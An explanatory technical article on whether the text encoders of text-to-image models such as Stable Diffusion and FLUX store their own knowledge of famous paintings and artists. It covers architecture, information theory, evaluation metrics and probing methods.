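# Does the text encoder of a text-to-image model hold its own knowledge of famous works and artists?

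## How a prompt reaches the image generator

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most open models have two main parts: a *text encoder*, which turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), and an *image generator*, which uses those vectors to guide it in turning random noise into an image. Developers usually reuse an encoder from an earlier project and train only the generator to produce images.

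Given the prompt "a photo of the Mona Lisa", Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, draws something close to Leonardo's painting. Some of the model's weights must therefore link the name to the painting. The link could be in the text encoder, in which case the vectors it produces already contain a lot of information about how the painting looks. It could be in the image generator, in which case the vectors do little more than identify the painting. Or it could depend on both, with the vectors leading to the painting only in a generator trained to use them. The difference matters for removing a living artist's style from a model, and for understanding why a name that worked in one version fails in the next.

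How the parts connect, and what each of them trained on, already narrows the possible answers.

### From the prompt to 77 vectors

Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, OpenAI's pair of encoders for text and images. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the tokeniser converts text to lower case and splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152 entries. Byte pair encoding builds this vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together, so a common word becomes one token and a rare word becomes several.

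Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* that the tokeniser of T5, another common encoder, splits about 32% of the words in a standard set of image captions into several tokens. An artist's unusual surname may well reach the encoder as several tokens, which the encoder then has to combine into one name.

The example prompt has six tokens, if "mona" and "lisa" count as one each. Stable Diffusion 1 always works with 77 positions. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) describes their layout as a start token, the prompt, an end-of-text token, and padding to fill the rest. For the example prompt, that is 1 + 6 + 1 + 69 positions. (The CLIP paper gives a maximum length of 76, but Stable Diffusion has 77.) The padding repeats the end-of-text token and affects the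 image more than filler should.

Each position starts with a stored vector for its token, combined with one for its place in the sequence. Twelve transformer layers then update these vectors. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between positions, and a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. The encoder outputs one vector of 768 numbers per position, called an *embedding*, so its full output is a table of 77 rows and 768 columns.

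The attention step in CLIP runs one way only. In general, attention replaces the vector at position $i$ with a weighted average over the sequence,

$$y_i=\sum_j w_{i,j}\,x_j ,$$

and CLIP's mask sets $w_{i,j}=0$ whenever $j>i$. A position can draw on itself and on what stands before it, never on what follows. So CLIP computes the vector at "mona" with no access to "lisa". It comes out exactly the same, number for number, in "a photo of the Mona monkey". Only at "lisa" can the two halves of the name combine, and every later position, including the end-of-text token, can draw on the result. Radford and colleagues did not choose the mask for the sake of meaning: they wanted to keep open the option of starting from a pretrained language model, or of adding a language-modelling task.

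T5's encoder has no such mask. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, calls its attention fully visible because each position can draw on the entire input. The vector at "Mona" can therefore already represent the painting. Anyone looking for a name at a particular token needs to know which kind of encoder the model uses, because under a one-way mask the vector at the first word can't reflect the rest of the name.

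### How a U-Net reads the vectors

The image generator in Stable Diffusion 1 is a U-Net, a convolutional network with about 860 million parameters. It does not work on pixels. A separate autoencoder compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and the U-Net removes noise from that grid step by step until the autoencoder can turn it back into a picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, proposed this design together with the means by which text gets in, cross-attention:

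$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$$Q=W_Q^{(i)}\,\varphi_i(z_t),\qquad K=W_K^{(i)}\,\tau(y),\qquad V=W_V^{(i)}\,\tau(y)$$

Here $y$ is the prompt, $\tau(y)$ is the table of text vectors, and $\varphi_i(z_t)$ is the U-Net's representation of the noisy latent at layer $i$, with one row per image location. Each image location produces a query, and each text position produces a key and a value. The dot products of a query with the 77 keys give 77 scores. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query, keeps the scores from getting too large, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. The location receives the weighted sum of the 77 values. For a patch where a face is forming, most of the weight might fall on "lisa", while for a background patch it might fall on other tokens.

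The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ belong to the U-Net, and each cross-attention layer has its own pair. So the encoder supplies a vector for "lisa", but that vector's effect on the picture depends on the generator's learned weights. Even if the encoder held a perfect description of the painting, these matrices would have to convert it into a form the U-Net could use.

In this design every layer of the U-Net receives the same text vectors, and nothing in the U-Net changes them. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, count 70 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion XL, all of which receive one static set of embeddings. An experimenter can therefore treat $\tau(y)$ as the boundary between encoder and generator, and can swap the vectors for a single layer while leaving the others alone. DeepFloyd IF, a U-Net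 model with a T5 encoder, differs slightly because its keys and values come from the image representation as well as from the text, so an image location can attend to other image locations in the same step.

### How a diffusion transformer reads them

Stable Diffusion 3 dropped the U-Net for a diffusion transformer. In Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the developers cut the latent into patches of 2 × 2 and turn each patch into a vector. An image of 1024 × 1024 pixels becomes a sequence of 4,096 image vectors. The text vectors join the same sequence, and attention runs over all of it at once. With $h$ for the image vectors, $e$ for the text vectors and a semicolon for stacking one set under the other:

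$$Q=[\,hW_Q^{\text{img}};\;eW_Q^{\text{txt}}\,],\quad K=[\,hW_K^{\text{img}};\;eW_K^{\text{txt}}\,],\quad V=[\,hW_V^{\text{img}};\;eW_V^{\text{txt}}\,]$$

*Joint attention* keeps the same softmax formula, but text positions now produce queries too, so each transformer block updates the text vectors along with the image vectors. It has no one-way mask, so "mona" can draw on "lisa", which CLIP's mask prevents.

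Stable Diffusion 3 uses separate weights for image and text, an arrangement Esser and colleagues compare to two independent transformers joined only in the attention step. Its generator therefore contains, in effect, a second text network, which learned from captions and pictures together. This makes the text encoder's role harder to separate from the generator's than in a U-Net. If a middle block adds details of the painting to the vector at "lisa", the generator's weights have put those details in a text vector. Staniszewski and colleagues point out that feeding a different prompt's embedding directly into one chosen layer also doesn't suit these models, since each layer normally receives text vectors that the previous one has already modified. They instead store the text keys and values from a run with the other prompt and paste those in.

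Stable Diffusion 3 builds its text sequence from the outputs of three encoders. Two are CLIP models, which produce vectors of 768 and 1,280 numbers at each of 77 positions. Stable Diffusion 3 joins the two vectors at each position end to end and pads the result with zeros to a width of 4,096. The third encoder, T5-XXL, adds another 77 positions, with vectors that are already 4,096 wide. A name in the prompt therefore appears twice among the 154 positions, once encoded by CLIP and once by T5.

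### The pooled vector

Besides the sequence, several models also pass on a single vector for the whole prompt. This *pooled* vector is CLIP's summary of the text, taken at the end-of-text token. Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 do not use it. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added it as an input to the U-Net of Stable Diffusion XL. Stable Diffusion 3 joins the pooled vectors from its two CLIP encoders into one vector of 2,048 numbers.

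It takes a different route from the sequence. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey of the field, writes the step for Stable Diffusion 3 as

$$\tilde c=\text{MLP}(\text{TimeEmb}(t))+\text{MLP}(\tilde y),$$

where $\tilde y$ is the pooled vector, $t$ the current stage of noise removal and each MLP a small network. The sum $\tilde c$ then adjusts the normalisation inside every block, rescaling and shifting activations across the whole sequence. Such a signal can tint the entire image but cannot by itself send one word to one place. Esser and colleagues say that the pooled vector keeps only coarse information about the text, which is their reason for supplying the full sequence as well.

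According to Spingarn and colleagues, FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer from Black Forest Labs, reads the full sequence from T5 but only the pooled vector from CLIP. T5 was never trained on images, so anything FLUX.1 gets from an encoder trained to match text with pictures of the Mona Lisa must come through CLIP's pooled vector. The information in that vector is coarse, but it could still be substantial for a famous name.

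### What each encoder had to learn

OpenAI trained CLIP's text encoder on 400 million pairs of an image and its text. It collected them from the internet by searching for 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs for each. The query list began with all words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and added, among other things, the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. The list presumably included the Mona Lisa but probably not a little-known illustrator, whose work would then have been collected only if it matched some other query.

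Training goes through these pairs in batches of $N=32{,}768$. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ that of caption $j$, both scaled to length one, and let $s_{ij}=e^{t}\,u_i\cdot v_j$ be their similarity times a learned factor. Written out as a formula, the pseudocode of Radford and colleagues gives

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

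The left-hand term is small when image $i$ fits its own caption better than it fits any other caption in the batch, and the right-hand term is small when caption $i$ fits its own image better than it fits any other image in the batch.

To match a caption containing "Mona Lisa" to its image, the text encoder has to produce a vector close to those of pictures of the painting and far from those of the other 32,767 images in the batch. This requires some visual information, since the vector must land where the image encoder puts the portrait, but much less than a description would contain. For example, the vector need not encode the position of the sitter's hands unless the batch contains another picture that differs in little else.

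The caption embedding $v_j$ also comes from only one position, the end-of-text token in the last layer. Kim and No stress that this token's vector is the only one CLIP's training optimises directly. The last-layer vector at "lisa" does not affect the loss, but the vector one layer below it does, because the end-of-text token draws on it in its final attention step. It therefore matters to some extent which layer a generator uses. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, write that to their knowledge all current models use the last layer. Stable Diffusion 1 does, but the papers on Stable Diffusion XL and 3 both say that these models take their CLIP vectors from the second-to-last layer.

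Stable Diffusion 2 replaced OpenAI's CLIP encoder with OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. OpenCLIP was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs. It is not fully independent of the original, because LAION-2B contains only pairs that passed a filter based on OpenAI's own CLIP models, as *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes. If OpenAI's model failed to connect a name with its pictures, fewer of those pairs may have entered OpenCLIP's training data.

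T5 learned from text alone. Its corpus, C4, holds about 750 gigabytes of cleaned English web text. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, says T5 was pretrained on 1 trillion tokens. Training removes 15% of the tokens in a passage, marks each gap and has the model fill in the missing words. T5 1.1, the version in Stable Diffusion 3, was pretrained only on this task, according to *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021).

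T5 learned to fill gaps in sentences such as "Leonardo painted the ___ in Florence", a task that facts about the Mona Lisa help with. Web text contains plenty of descriptions of her smile and the landscape behind her, and T5 could learn all of these. But it was trained only on text, so it can't encode visual details that people haven't put into words. The exact look of her face has to come from another part of the text-to-image model.

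Newer generators take their vectors from large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Sana and Lumina-Next use Gemma 2 from Google, Playground v3 uses Llama 3 from Meta, and the FLUX.2 models use Mistral or Qwen. These encoders learned to predict the next token and have a one-way mask like CLIP's, so the vectors for the first half of a name again contain no information from the second half. The last layer does not necessarily hold the most useful information. Wang and colleagues trained otherwise identical generators on different encoders and scored how well the images matched complex prompts. With Mistral-7B, the score was 0.675 when the generator used the last layer and 0.769 when it used a normalised average over all layers. T5-XXL scored 0.741 from its last layer. The prompts tested skills such as counting, negation and comparison, so the scores do not measure how well the encoders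 carry names.

Many current language models train on images as well as text. A text encoder of this kind falls somewhere between CLIP and T5. It may have processed pictures of the Mona Lisa, but it would have been trained to produce the right words about them, not to match them with captions as CLIP was. Some model families include both text-only and image-trained versions, so one has to look up the exact version to know what an encoder can have learned.

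### What stays frozen

When developers train the image generator, they normally leave the encoder's weights as they are. The encoder is then *frozen*. Spingarn and colleagues describe this as the common pattern from Stable Diffusion to FLUX.2. It was not always so: Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder and U-Net together, by minimising

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(y))\rVert^2\right],$$

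the squared error between the noise $\epsilon$ in the latent and the U-Net's prediction of it. In that set-up an error in drawing the Mona Lisa could change the encoder. With a frozen encoder the formula stays the same, but the correction stops at $W_K$ and $W_V$.

Stable Diffusion 3's text encoders were kept strictly separate from its image generator during training. Esser and colleagues ran every caption through the three encoders once, before training, and stored the results, so the encoders did not have to be in memory while the generator learned. Running one of them, T5, during training would have made each step 98% longer for a two-billion-parameter generator.

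A frozen encoder learns nothing from the generator's training images, so anything it holds about a painter was there beforehand. The generator can link a name to a style only if the name appears in its training captions. If the Mona Lisa is captioned only as "a woman with folded hands", the generator learns nothing about the words "Mona Lisa" from that image. Half of the captions for Stable Diffusion 3 came from CogVLM, a vision-language model that describes what is in a picture. The developers kept the original captions for the other half because they feared that using only synthetic ones would make the model forget concepts CogVLM did not know.

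| Model | Text encoder | What the encoder trained on | Image generator | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | CLIP ViT-L | OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs | U-Net, cross-attention | Podell and colleagues (developer) |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | LAION-2B, about 2 billion pairs | U-Net, cross-attention | Podell and colleagues (developer) |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | Both sets of pairs | U-Net, cross-attention and pooled vector | Podell and colleagues (developer) |
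| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG and T5-XXL | Both sets of pairs; web text for T5 | Diffusion transformer, joint attention and pooled vector | Esser and colleagues (developer) |
| DeepFloyd IF | T5 | Web text | U-Net, cross-attention that includes the image | Staniszewski and colleagues (outside researchers) |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | T5-XXL; CLIP ViT-L for the pooled vector only | Web text; OpenAI's pairs | Diffusion transformer, joint attention and pooled vector | Spingarn and colleagues (outside researchers) |
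| FLUX.2 | Mistral, about 24 billion parameters | Mistral's own training data | Diffusion transformer | Spingarn and colleagues (outside researchers) |
| FLUX.2 Klein-4B | Qwen3 | Qwen's own training data | Diffusion transformer | Spingarn and colleagues (outside researchers) |

Four of these models use the same CLIP ViT-L encoder, so anything a test of that encoder shows about a name applies to all four, though each generator may use it differently. The result may not apply to fine-tuned versions, because people who fine-tune a model on their own pictures sometimes train the encoder too, which changes its weights.

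## What would count as the encoder knowing the Mona Lisa

A text encoder is a fixed function: the same prompt always gives the same vectors. It therefore can't give the generator any information about the prompt that the prompt didn't already contain. In information theory this is the *data-processing inequality*, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write as

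$$I(t(X);Y)\le I(X;Y).$$

Here $X$ is an input, $t$ is any function of it, $Y$ is what we want to predict, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $X$ is the prompt's tokens, $t$ is the encoder and $Y$ is the picture that belongs to the prompt, then the encoder's vectors can't contain more information about the picture than the tokens do.

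In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that the language model BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information as the sentence they encode. This assumes that every sentence gets its own distinct vectors, so that one can in principle recover the sentence from them. The same argument applies to T5, to CLIP (except for capital letters, which its tokeniser discards), and even to an encoder with random weights. Given a distinct label for each token and enough captioned pictures, a generator could in principle learn to link "mona" and "lisa" to the painting without a trained encoder.

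### What an encoder can add

The inequality is about an ideal reader, with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of which pictures go with which words. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense the messages contain the enemy's plans in full, but nobody without the key can use them. They propose measuring *usable information* instead:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

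$\mathcal V$ is the set of predictors available to a given reader. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average prediction error (negative log-likelihood) any of them reaches with $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the same without $X$. Decryption increases the difference, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$, for most readers. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that decryption creates no new information and only makes the existing information more usable.

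Pimentel and colleagues found the gap between ideal and real readers in their own experiment. They trained small networks to predict a word's part of speech, once from BERT's vectors and once from fastText, a table with one fixed vector per word. One can recover the word from BERT's vector and then look it up in the table, so BERT must be at least as informative as fastText. Yet the networks did slightly better with fastText in six of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data.

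A text encoder can hold knowledge of its own in the sense that its weights store links between names, attributes and looks, learned from its own training data, and its vectors present those links in a form the generator can use. Suppose that a generator's captions never mention a certain minor Florentine painter. The generator can't guess his period from the tokens of his name alone. But if the encoder's training text placed him among Leonardo's contemporaries, his name may get a vector near theirs, and the generator can then draw a plausible Renaissance panel. If the generator would otherwise have had to choose among four equally likely periods, the encoder has made two bits of information usable.

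### Four different claims

"The encoder knows the Mona Lisa" could mean any of these:

1. The encoder tells the name from other strings, so that "Mona Lisa" and "Mona monkey" get different vectors.
2. It holds facts about the work, such as its painter, period and subject.
3. It holds something of the work's appearance, beyond what would fit many other portraits.
4. The generator uses what the encoder holds.

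Even an encoder with random weights can tell strings apart, but it needs training to hold facts. Facts and appearance overlap, because "a seated woman with folded hands" is both a fact about the painting and a partial description of how it looks. It helps to reserve "appearance" for details that distinguish this painting from others with the same description. The encoder could hold any of this information whether or not the generator uses it.

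A text-only encoder such as T5 can hold facts and descriptions without being trained on pictures. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, found an example in FLUX, which failed to draw a tuba. They inserted the encoder's vectors for "tuba" into the template "describe <item>" and ran the complete T5 model, including the decoder that FLUX leaves out, which produced "a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece."

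This description is correct, but it would also fit a trumpet. The decoder also has knowledge in its own weights, so the vectors may hold the description, or they may only identify the tuba well enough for the decoder to supply it. The test rules out that T5 as a whole lacks the concept, but it doesn't show that the vectors FLUX receives describe a tuba.

A generator could reproduce much of a painting from a good description. If T5 gives "Mona Lisa" vectors similar to those for "half-length portrait", "folded hands" and "hazy landscape", a generator that learned these phrases from other pictures could assemble the composition, though it would presumably draw a different woman.

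### What an image can reveal

In the table below, an encoder "knows" the name if it holds facts about the work or some information about what it looks like. A generator "can draw" the work if some input would make it produce the work, even if the name doesn't.

| Encoder | Generator | Image predicted for "a photo of the Mona Lisa" |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the name | Can draw the work | The painting, if the generator has learned to use the encoder's vectors for it |
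| Knows the name | Cannot draw the work | A portrait that fits the description but has the wrong face and details |
| Does not know the name | Can draw the work | The painting, if the generator itself linked the tokens to it in training; otherwise some other woman, although a learned embedding might still produce the painting |
| Does not know the name | Cannot draw the work | Some other woman, or an image based on one of the words |

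So even a perfect Mona Lisa doesn't show that the encoder knows anything about the painting, because the generator may have learned to produce it from the tokens' identity alone. A failed image is even weaker evidence, since it is compatible with all four rows, including the first, where both parts have what they need but the generator never learned to use it.

Kaplan and colleagues tried to separate failures of the generator from gaps in the encoder's knowledge. In FLUX-schnell, when no single token's vector was enough to produce an item, the item was also missing from the image made from all its tokens in 88% of cases. They ran the description test on these neglected items. T5 described 67% of them correctly, and they attributed those failures to the generator. It described the other 33% wrongly or incompletely, which they attributed to the encoder. The 67% probably overestimates what the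 encoder holds, because the decoder may have contributed to the descriptions. It is also weak evidence about obscure artists, because the researchers had removed prompts with rare words.

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) similarly separates failures in the encoder's representation of the prompt from limits on what the generator can draw, based on a comparison of CLIP-based models with DeepFloyd, which uses T5. It notes that a generator may draw a fraction wrongly even if the encoder has represented it correctly.

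Artist names raise the same ambiguity. Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, found that artists' names often had little or no effect on style in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, even in simple prompts. They suspect that the developers filtered the training data, but say the models may still be able to produce a style when the prompt describes it. If so, the generator can draw the style and lacks only a link to it from the artist's name. The images alone don't show whether the encoder is part of the reason that link is missing.

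Looking inside the encoder doesn't always settle the question either. *Diffusion Lens* (2024) generates images from the encoder's intermediate layers and separates prompts that fail at every layer from prompts that succeed at an earlier layer but fail at the last. The second pattern was rare for famous people and unfamiliar animals, so most failures on these names occurred at every layer. Such failures are ambiguous because the same generator draws the image for every layer. If it can't draw an animal, every layer will appear to lack knowledge of that animal.

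A model can fail to draw something for reasons other than missing knowledge. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, FLUX drew the animal for "standing zebra" but a zebra crossing for "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station". *TIE* (2026) describes related problems in CLIP encoders, where a requested concept is missing from the image or an attribute appears on the wrong object. A test of whether the encoder knows a name should therefore start with a short prompt.

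### When the encoder counts as a separate locus

Calling the encoder a separate *locus* of knowledge, a place that holds it independently of the generator, requires evidence on four points.

The knowledge should be *readable without the generator*. For example, a predictor should be able to identify a painter's period from the encoder's vectors alone, even for names that were not used to fit it. Otherwise, the predictor could have memorised which name goes with which answer.

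The generator should also *use* this information. One way to test this is to change a single attribute in the vectors for "Mona Lisa", such as the period, and check whether the image changes in that respect and stays the same in others. This is more informative than swapping in the vectors for another painting, which would change the image even if the vectors were arbitrary labels.

The knowledge should be *changeable in the encoder alone*. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) edited a single layer of Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder and largely removed Van Gogh's style from the output. This appears to meet the criterion, but the edit works by making the vectors for one caption resemble those for another, which would work just as well if "Van Gogh" were only a label that the generator looks up. The result therefore shows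 that the name passes through the encoder before the model produces the style, but not that the encoder stores what the style looks like.

Finally, the knowledge should *carry over when the encoder is used with another generator*. This criterion is the most demanding and the easiest to test badly, because the new generator must be trained to use the encoder's vectors. If its training captions include "Mona Lisa", it may learn the painting during that training. A clean test uses a work whose name doesn't appear in those captions, and checks that the generator can't draw the work from that name with a different encoder.

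An encoder could meet all four criteria for Van Gogh and none for a little-known illustrator, so each conclusion applies only to one encoder and one name (or a group of similar names).

### Measuring whether the image is right

Most studies in this area score images with CLIPScore, which *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced for judging image captions without human-written references. One runs the image and the text through CLIP and compares the two embeddings. With $c$ for the text embedding and $v$ for the image embedding,

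$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=w\cdot\max(\cos(c,v),\,0).$$

Papers multiply the cosine by different factors $w$. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the original value of 2.5, *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (2024) uses 100 for text-to-image models, and some papers report the plain cosine. A cosine of 0.28 can therefore appear as 0.70, 28 or 0.28, so one can't compare scores between papers without checking which factor each used.

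The bigger problem is using CLIP to score images from a model that has a CLIP encoder. Rambhatla and Misra (2023), in *SelfEval*, compared two latent diffusion models, one with the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and one with that of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. On all three of their prompt sets, each model outscored the other when its own CLIP was used for scoring. A difference in image quality can't explain a ranking that reverses when the scorer changes. They hypothesize that the images retain some trace of the encoder that guided them.

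*On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders* (2023) answers the same objection by arguing that its two uses of CLIP are disentangled, because its training maximises the likelihood of images and not the CLIP score. That rules out direct optimisation for the score, but not errors shared by the encoder and CLIPScore, which matter most for names. Suppose CLIP wrongly associates an illustrator's name with anime. A generator that follows CLIP's vectors draws anime, and CLIPScore gives the image a high score for matching the name. If CLIP has no useful association with the name, even a genuine drawing by the illustrator may score poorly. CLIPScore measures agreement with CLIP's own associations, so it can't independently test whether they are correct.

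Basu and colleagues used CLIPScore to judge interventions on a CLIP encoder, but they based the threshold for a successful image on people's ratings of a small validation set of ten prompts per visual attribute. Human ratings like these help as long as the raters know the work or have a picture of it to compare with.

Comparing the generated image with the real work avoids the text side of CLIP entirely. For a single painting, the natural choice is *copy-detection similarity*. This uses a network trained to match an image with cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of it to compare the output with a photograph of the Mona Lisa. A high score is strong evidence that the output shows that specific painting, but a low score doesn't rule out a loose, recognisable version.

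Testing knowledge of an artist requires measuring *style similarity*, because a new picture in Van Gogh's manner copies none of his works. Su and colleagues averaged the embeddings of an artist's real pictures and measured how close each generated image came to the average. With simple prompts, the mean similarity was 0.590 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.522 for PixArt-Σ, another open model. They computed the embeddings with CLIP's image encoder, so the scores still depend on which images CLIP encodes as similar, though not on how it encodes the artist's name. An image encoder from outside the CLIP family would be safer for evaluating a CLIP-based model.

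Other measures use a model that answers questions about the image. *EvalGIM* (2024), a library of evaluation tools, includes VQAScore, the probability that such a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what a given text describes. EvalGIM also warns that CLIPScore may reward stereotypical images, so a picture of a generic Renaissance woman might score too high. But a question-answering model must also have learned what the name "Mona Lisa" refers to, so asking about visible details, such as whether her hands are folded, is more reliable than asking whether the image is the Mona Lisa.

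Rambhatla and Misra's method doesn't need a separate judge to score the images. It adds noise to a real image and estimates how likely the generator is to recover the image under each of several captions. They used it to test colours, counting and similar skills, but it could also test whether the model is more likely to recover the real Mona Lisa under its correct title than under an invented one. The result would still measure the encoder and generator together.

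### Controls

An *invented name* shows how much of a name's effect comes from its form alone. "A portrait by Giancarlo Verrosini" may well produce something old and Italian, although no such painter was in any model's training data. Only what a real name adds beyond this can count as knowledge of the artist. Su and colleagues made a related comparison between images generated with and without the name, keeping the rest of the prompt and the random seed the same. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average CLIP similarity between the two images was 0.520 with simple prompts and 0.643 with complex ones, so the name made less difference when the prompt contained more detail.

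*Equally rare names* are necessary for comparing two artists or two encoders. If an encoder succeeds on Leonardo and fails on an obscure illustrator, the cause could be how many captions mention each artist or how many tokens each name has. Ideally, the names match on both.

An *untrained encoder*, with the same architecture but random weights, shows what a predictor can extract from the words themselves. High accuracy means little without such a baseline. In the part-of-speech experiment, BERT's vectors supplied more than 76% of the relevant information in every language, but they improved on one fixed vector per word by less than 9% even in the best case.

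The last control is to use *several random seeds*, the same ones in every condition. Kaplan and colleagues generated five images per prompt, and the failure analysis in *Diffusion Lens* counted a prompt as failed only if at least 75% of its images were wrong. The number of seeds needed depends on how often the name produces the painting. If a model draws the Mona Lisa for 30% of seeds, there is a $0.7^5$, or about 17%, chance that all five images will miss it and the name will look unknown. With twenty seeds, that chance falls below 0.1%.

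## Testing the encoder without an image generator

The easiest way to study a text encoder is to test it without the generator. Researchers give the encoder the names of works or artists and measure the vectors it returns, so the results don't depend on whether a generator can draw the work. These tests can't show whether a generator uses the knowledge the encoder holds.

### Two names for one painting

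The Mona Lisa goes by several names. Italians call it "La Gioconda", and "Leonardo's portrait of Lisa del Giocondo" picks out the same painting by description. If an encoder has learned that these belong together, it should place them nearer to "Mona Lisa" than a string that only looks similar, such as "Mona Smith". With $E$ for the encoder's vector, one computes the margin

$$m=\cos\big(E(\text{Mona Lisa}),E(\text{alias})\big)-\cos\big(E(\text{Mona Lisa}),E(\text{control})\big)$$

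and checks whether it is positive. The size of $m$ means little on its own, because the cosine between two unrelated prompts can be high in one encoder and low in another.

For CLIP, $E$ should be the end-of-text embedding, which draws on the whole name. T5 has no summary vector, so $E$ has to be the average of the vectors at the name's tokens. That average still depends heavily on the individual tokens, which favours "Mona Smith" over an alias that shares no word with the title.

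Shared words are the usual source of error. "Leonardo's portrait of Lisa del Giocondo" shares the word "Lisa" with "Mona Lisa", so some of the similarity comes from spelling alone. "La Gioconda" is a better test because it shares no words with "Mona Lisa". A better control for it is another Italian title for a portrait of a woman, such as Raphael's "La Fornarina". If both titles are equally close to "Mona Lisa", the encoder may have captured only that each sounds like an Italian portrait. For the description, a fair control is "Leonardo's portrait of Cecilia Gallerani", which names another of his sitters. "La Gioconda" is also an opera by Ponchielli, which can lower its similarity to "Mona Lisa" even if the encoder links the two titles, so it helps to include the word "painting" in every prompt.

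A single margin could be positive by luck. Many works have two names ("Whistler's Mother" is formally "Arrangement in Grey and Black No. 1"), so one can repeat the test on, say, thirty of them. If the alias and the control were equally likely to score higher on each work, the alias would score higher on 20 or more of the thirty only about 5% of the time.

An encoder that passes has learned a fact about the work, but not necessarily anything about its appearance. T5 could pass after training on sentences like "the Mona Lisa, also known as La Gioconda".

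### Probes for painter, century and movement

A *probe* is a small classifier that one trains on embeddings to find out whether they hold a given fact in readable form. The simplest kind is linear. Given the embedding $e$ of a name, it assigns each possible answer $c$, such as "fifteenth century", the probability

$$p(c\mid e)=\frac{\exp(w_c\cdot e+b_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(w_{c'}\cdot e+b_{c'})},$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and $b$ on names with known answers.

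Only accuracy on names outside the training set is evidence of the encoder's knowledge. CLIP ViT-L's vectors have 768 dimensions, so a linear classifier can perfectly split up to 769 of them (in general position) into two groups, whatever their labels. With 500 painters, it could therefore score perfectly on the training names even if the encoder held no knowledge of them.

A probe for century or movement is tested on artists who were left out of its training. This doesn't work for a probe that identifies the painter, because it can't predict a label that was absent from its training. It is tested on held-out works instead, so it trains on some of Rembrandt's titles and has to attribute others to him. Titles that reveal the painter, such as "Van Gogh's Chair", have to be excluded.

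The typical error is to credit the encoder with knowledge that the spelling of a name reveals. "Giovanni" suggests Italy and "van der" suggests the Netherlands, and either narrows down the century. A second probe corrects for this by using the average of the name's raw token vectors, which are the stored vectors that enter the encoder's first layer. Any improvement over that probe's score when using the full encoder comes from the encoder's layers.

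This baseline can also understate the encoder's knowledge. The encoder's developers trained the stored vectors along with its other weights, so a famous surname that forms a single token may already have facts in its stored vector. The raw-token probe then does well too, leaving only a small difference between the two probes. A third probe, on a random vector for each token, separates learned facts from hints in the name such as "van der", because random vectors preserve only the hints.

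### Matching names to paintings with CLIP's image half

Stable Diffusion leaves out CLIP's image encoder, but anyone can use it to test the text encoder. The tester gives the image encoder a photograph of a painting and the text encoder a list of candidate names, then picks the name whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because CLIP gets no further training for the task.

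A blind guess among $K$ equally likely candidates is right with probability $1/K$, which is 0.1% for one painting and 1,000 titles. A single correct match can be weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because some names rank first for many paintings they don't belong to. If "Mona Lisa" also ranked first for 50 out of 500 other Renaissance portraits, the realistic chance level for a portrait would be 10%. The control is to run the same list of names on other paintings of the same kind and count how often each name wrongly ranks first.

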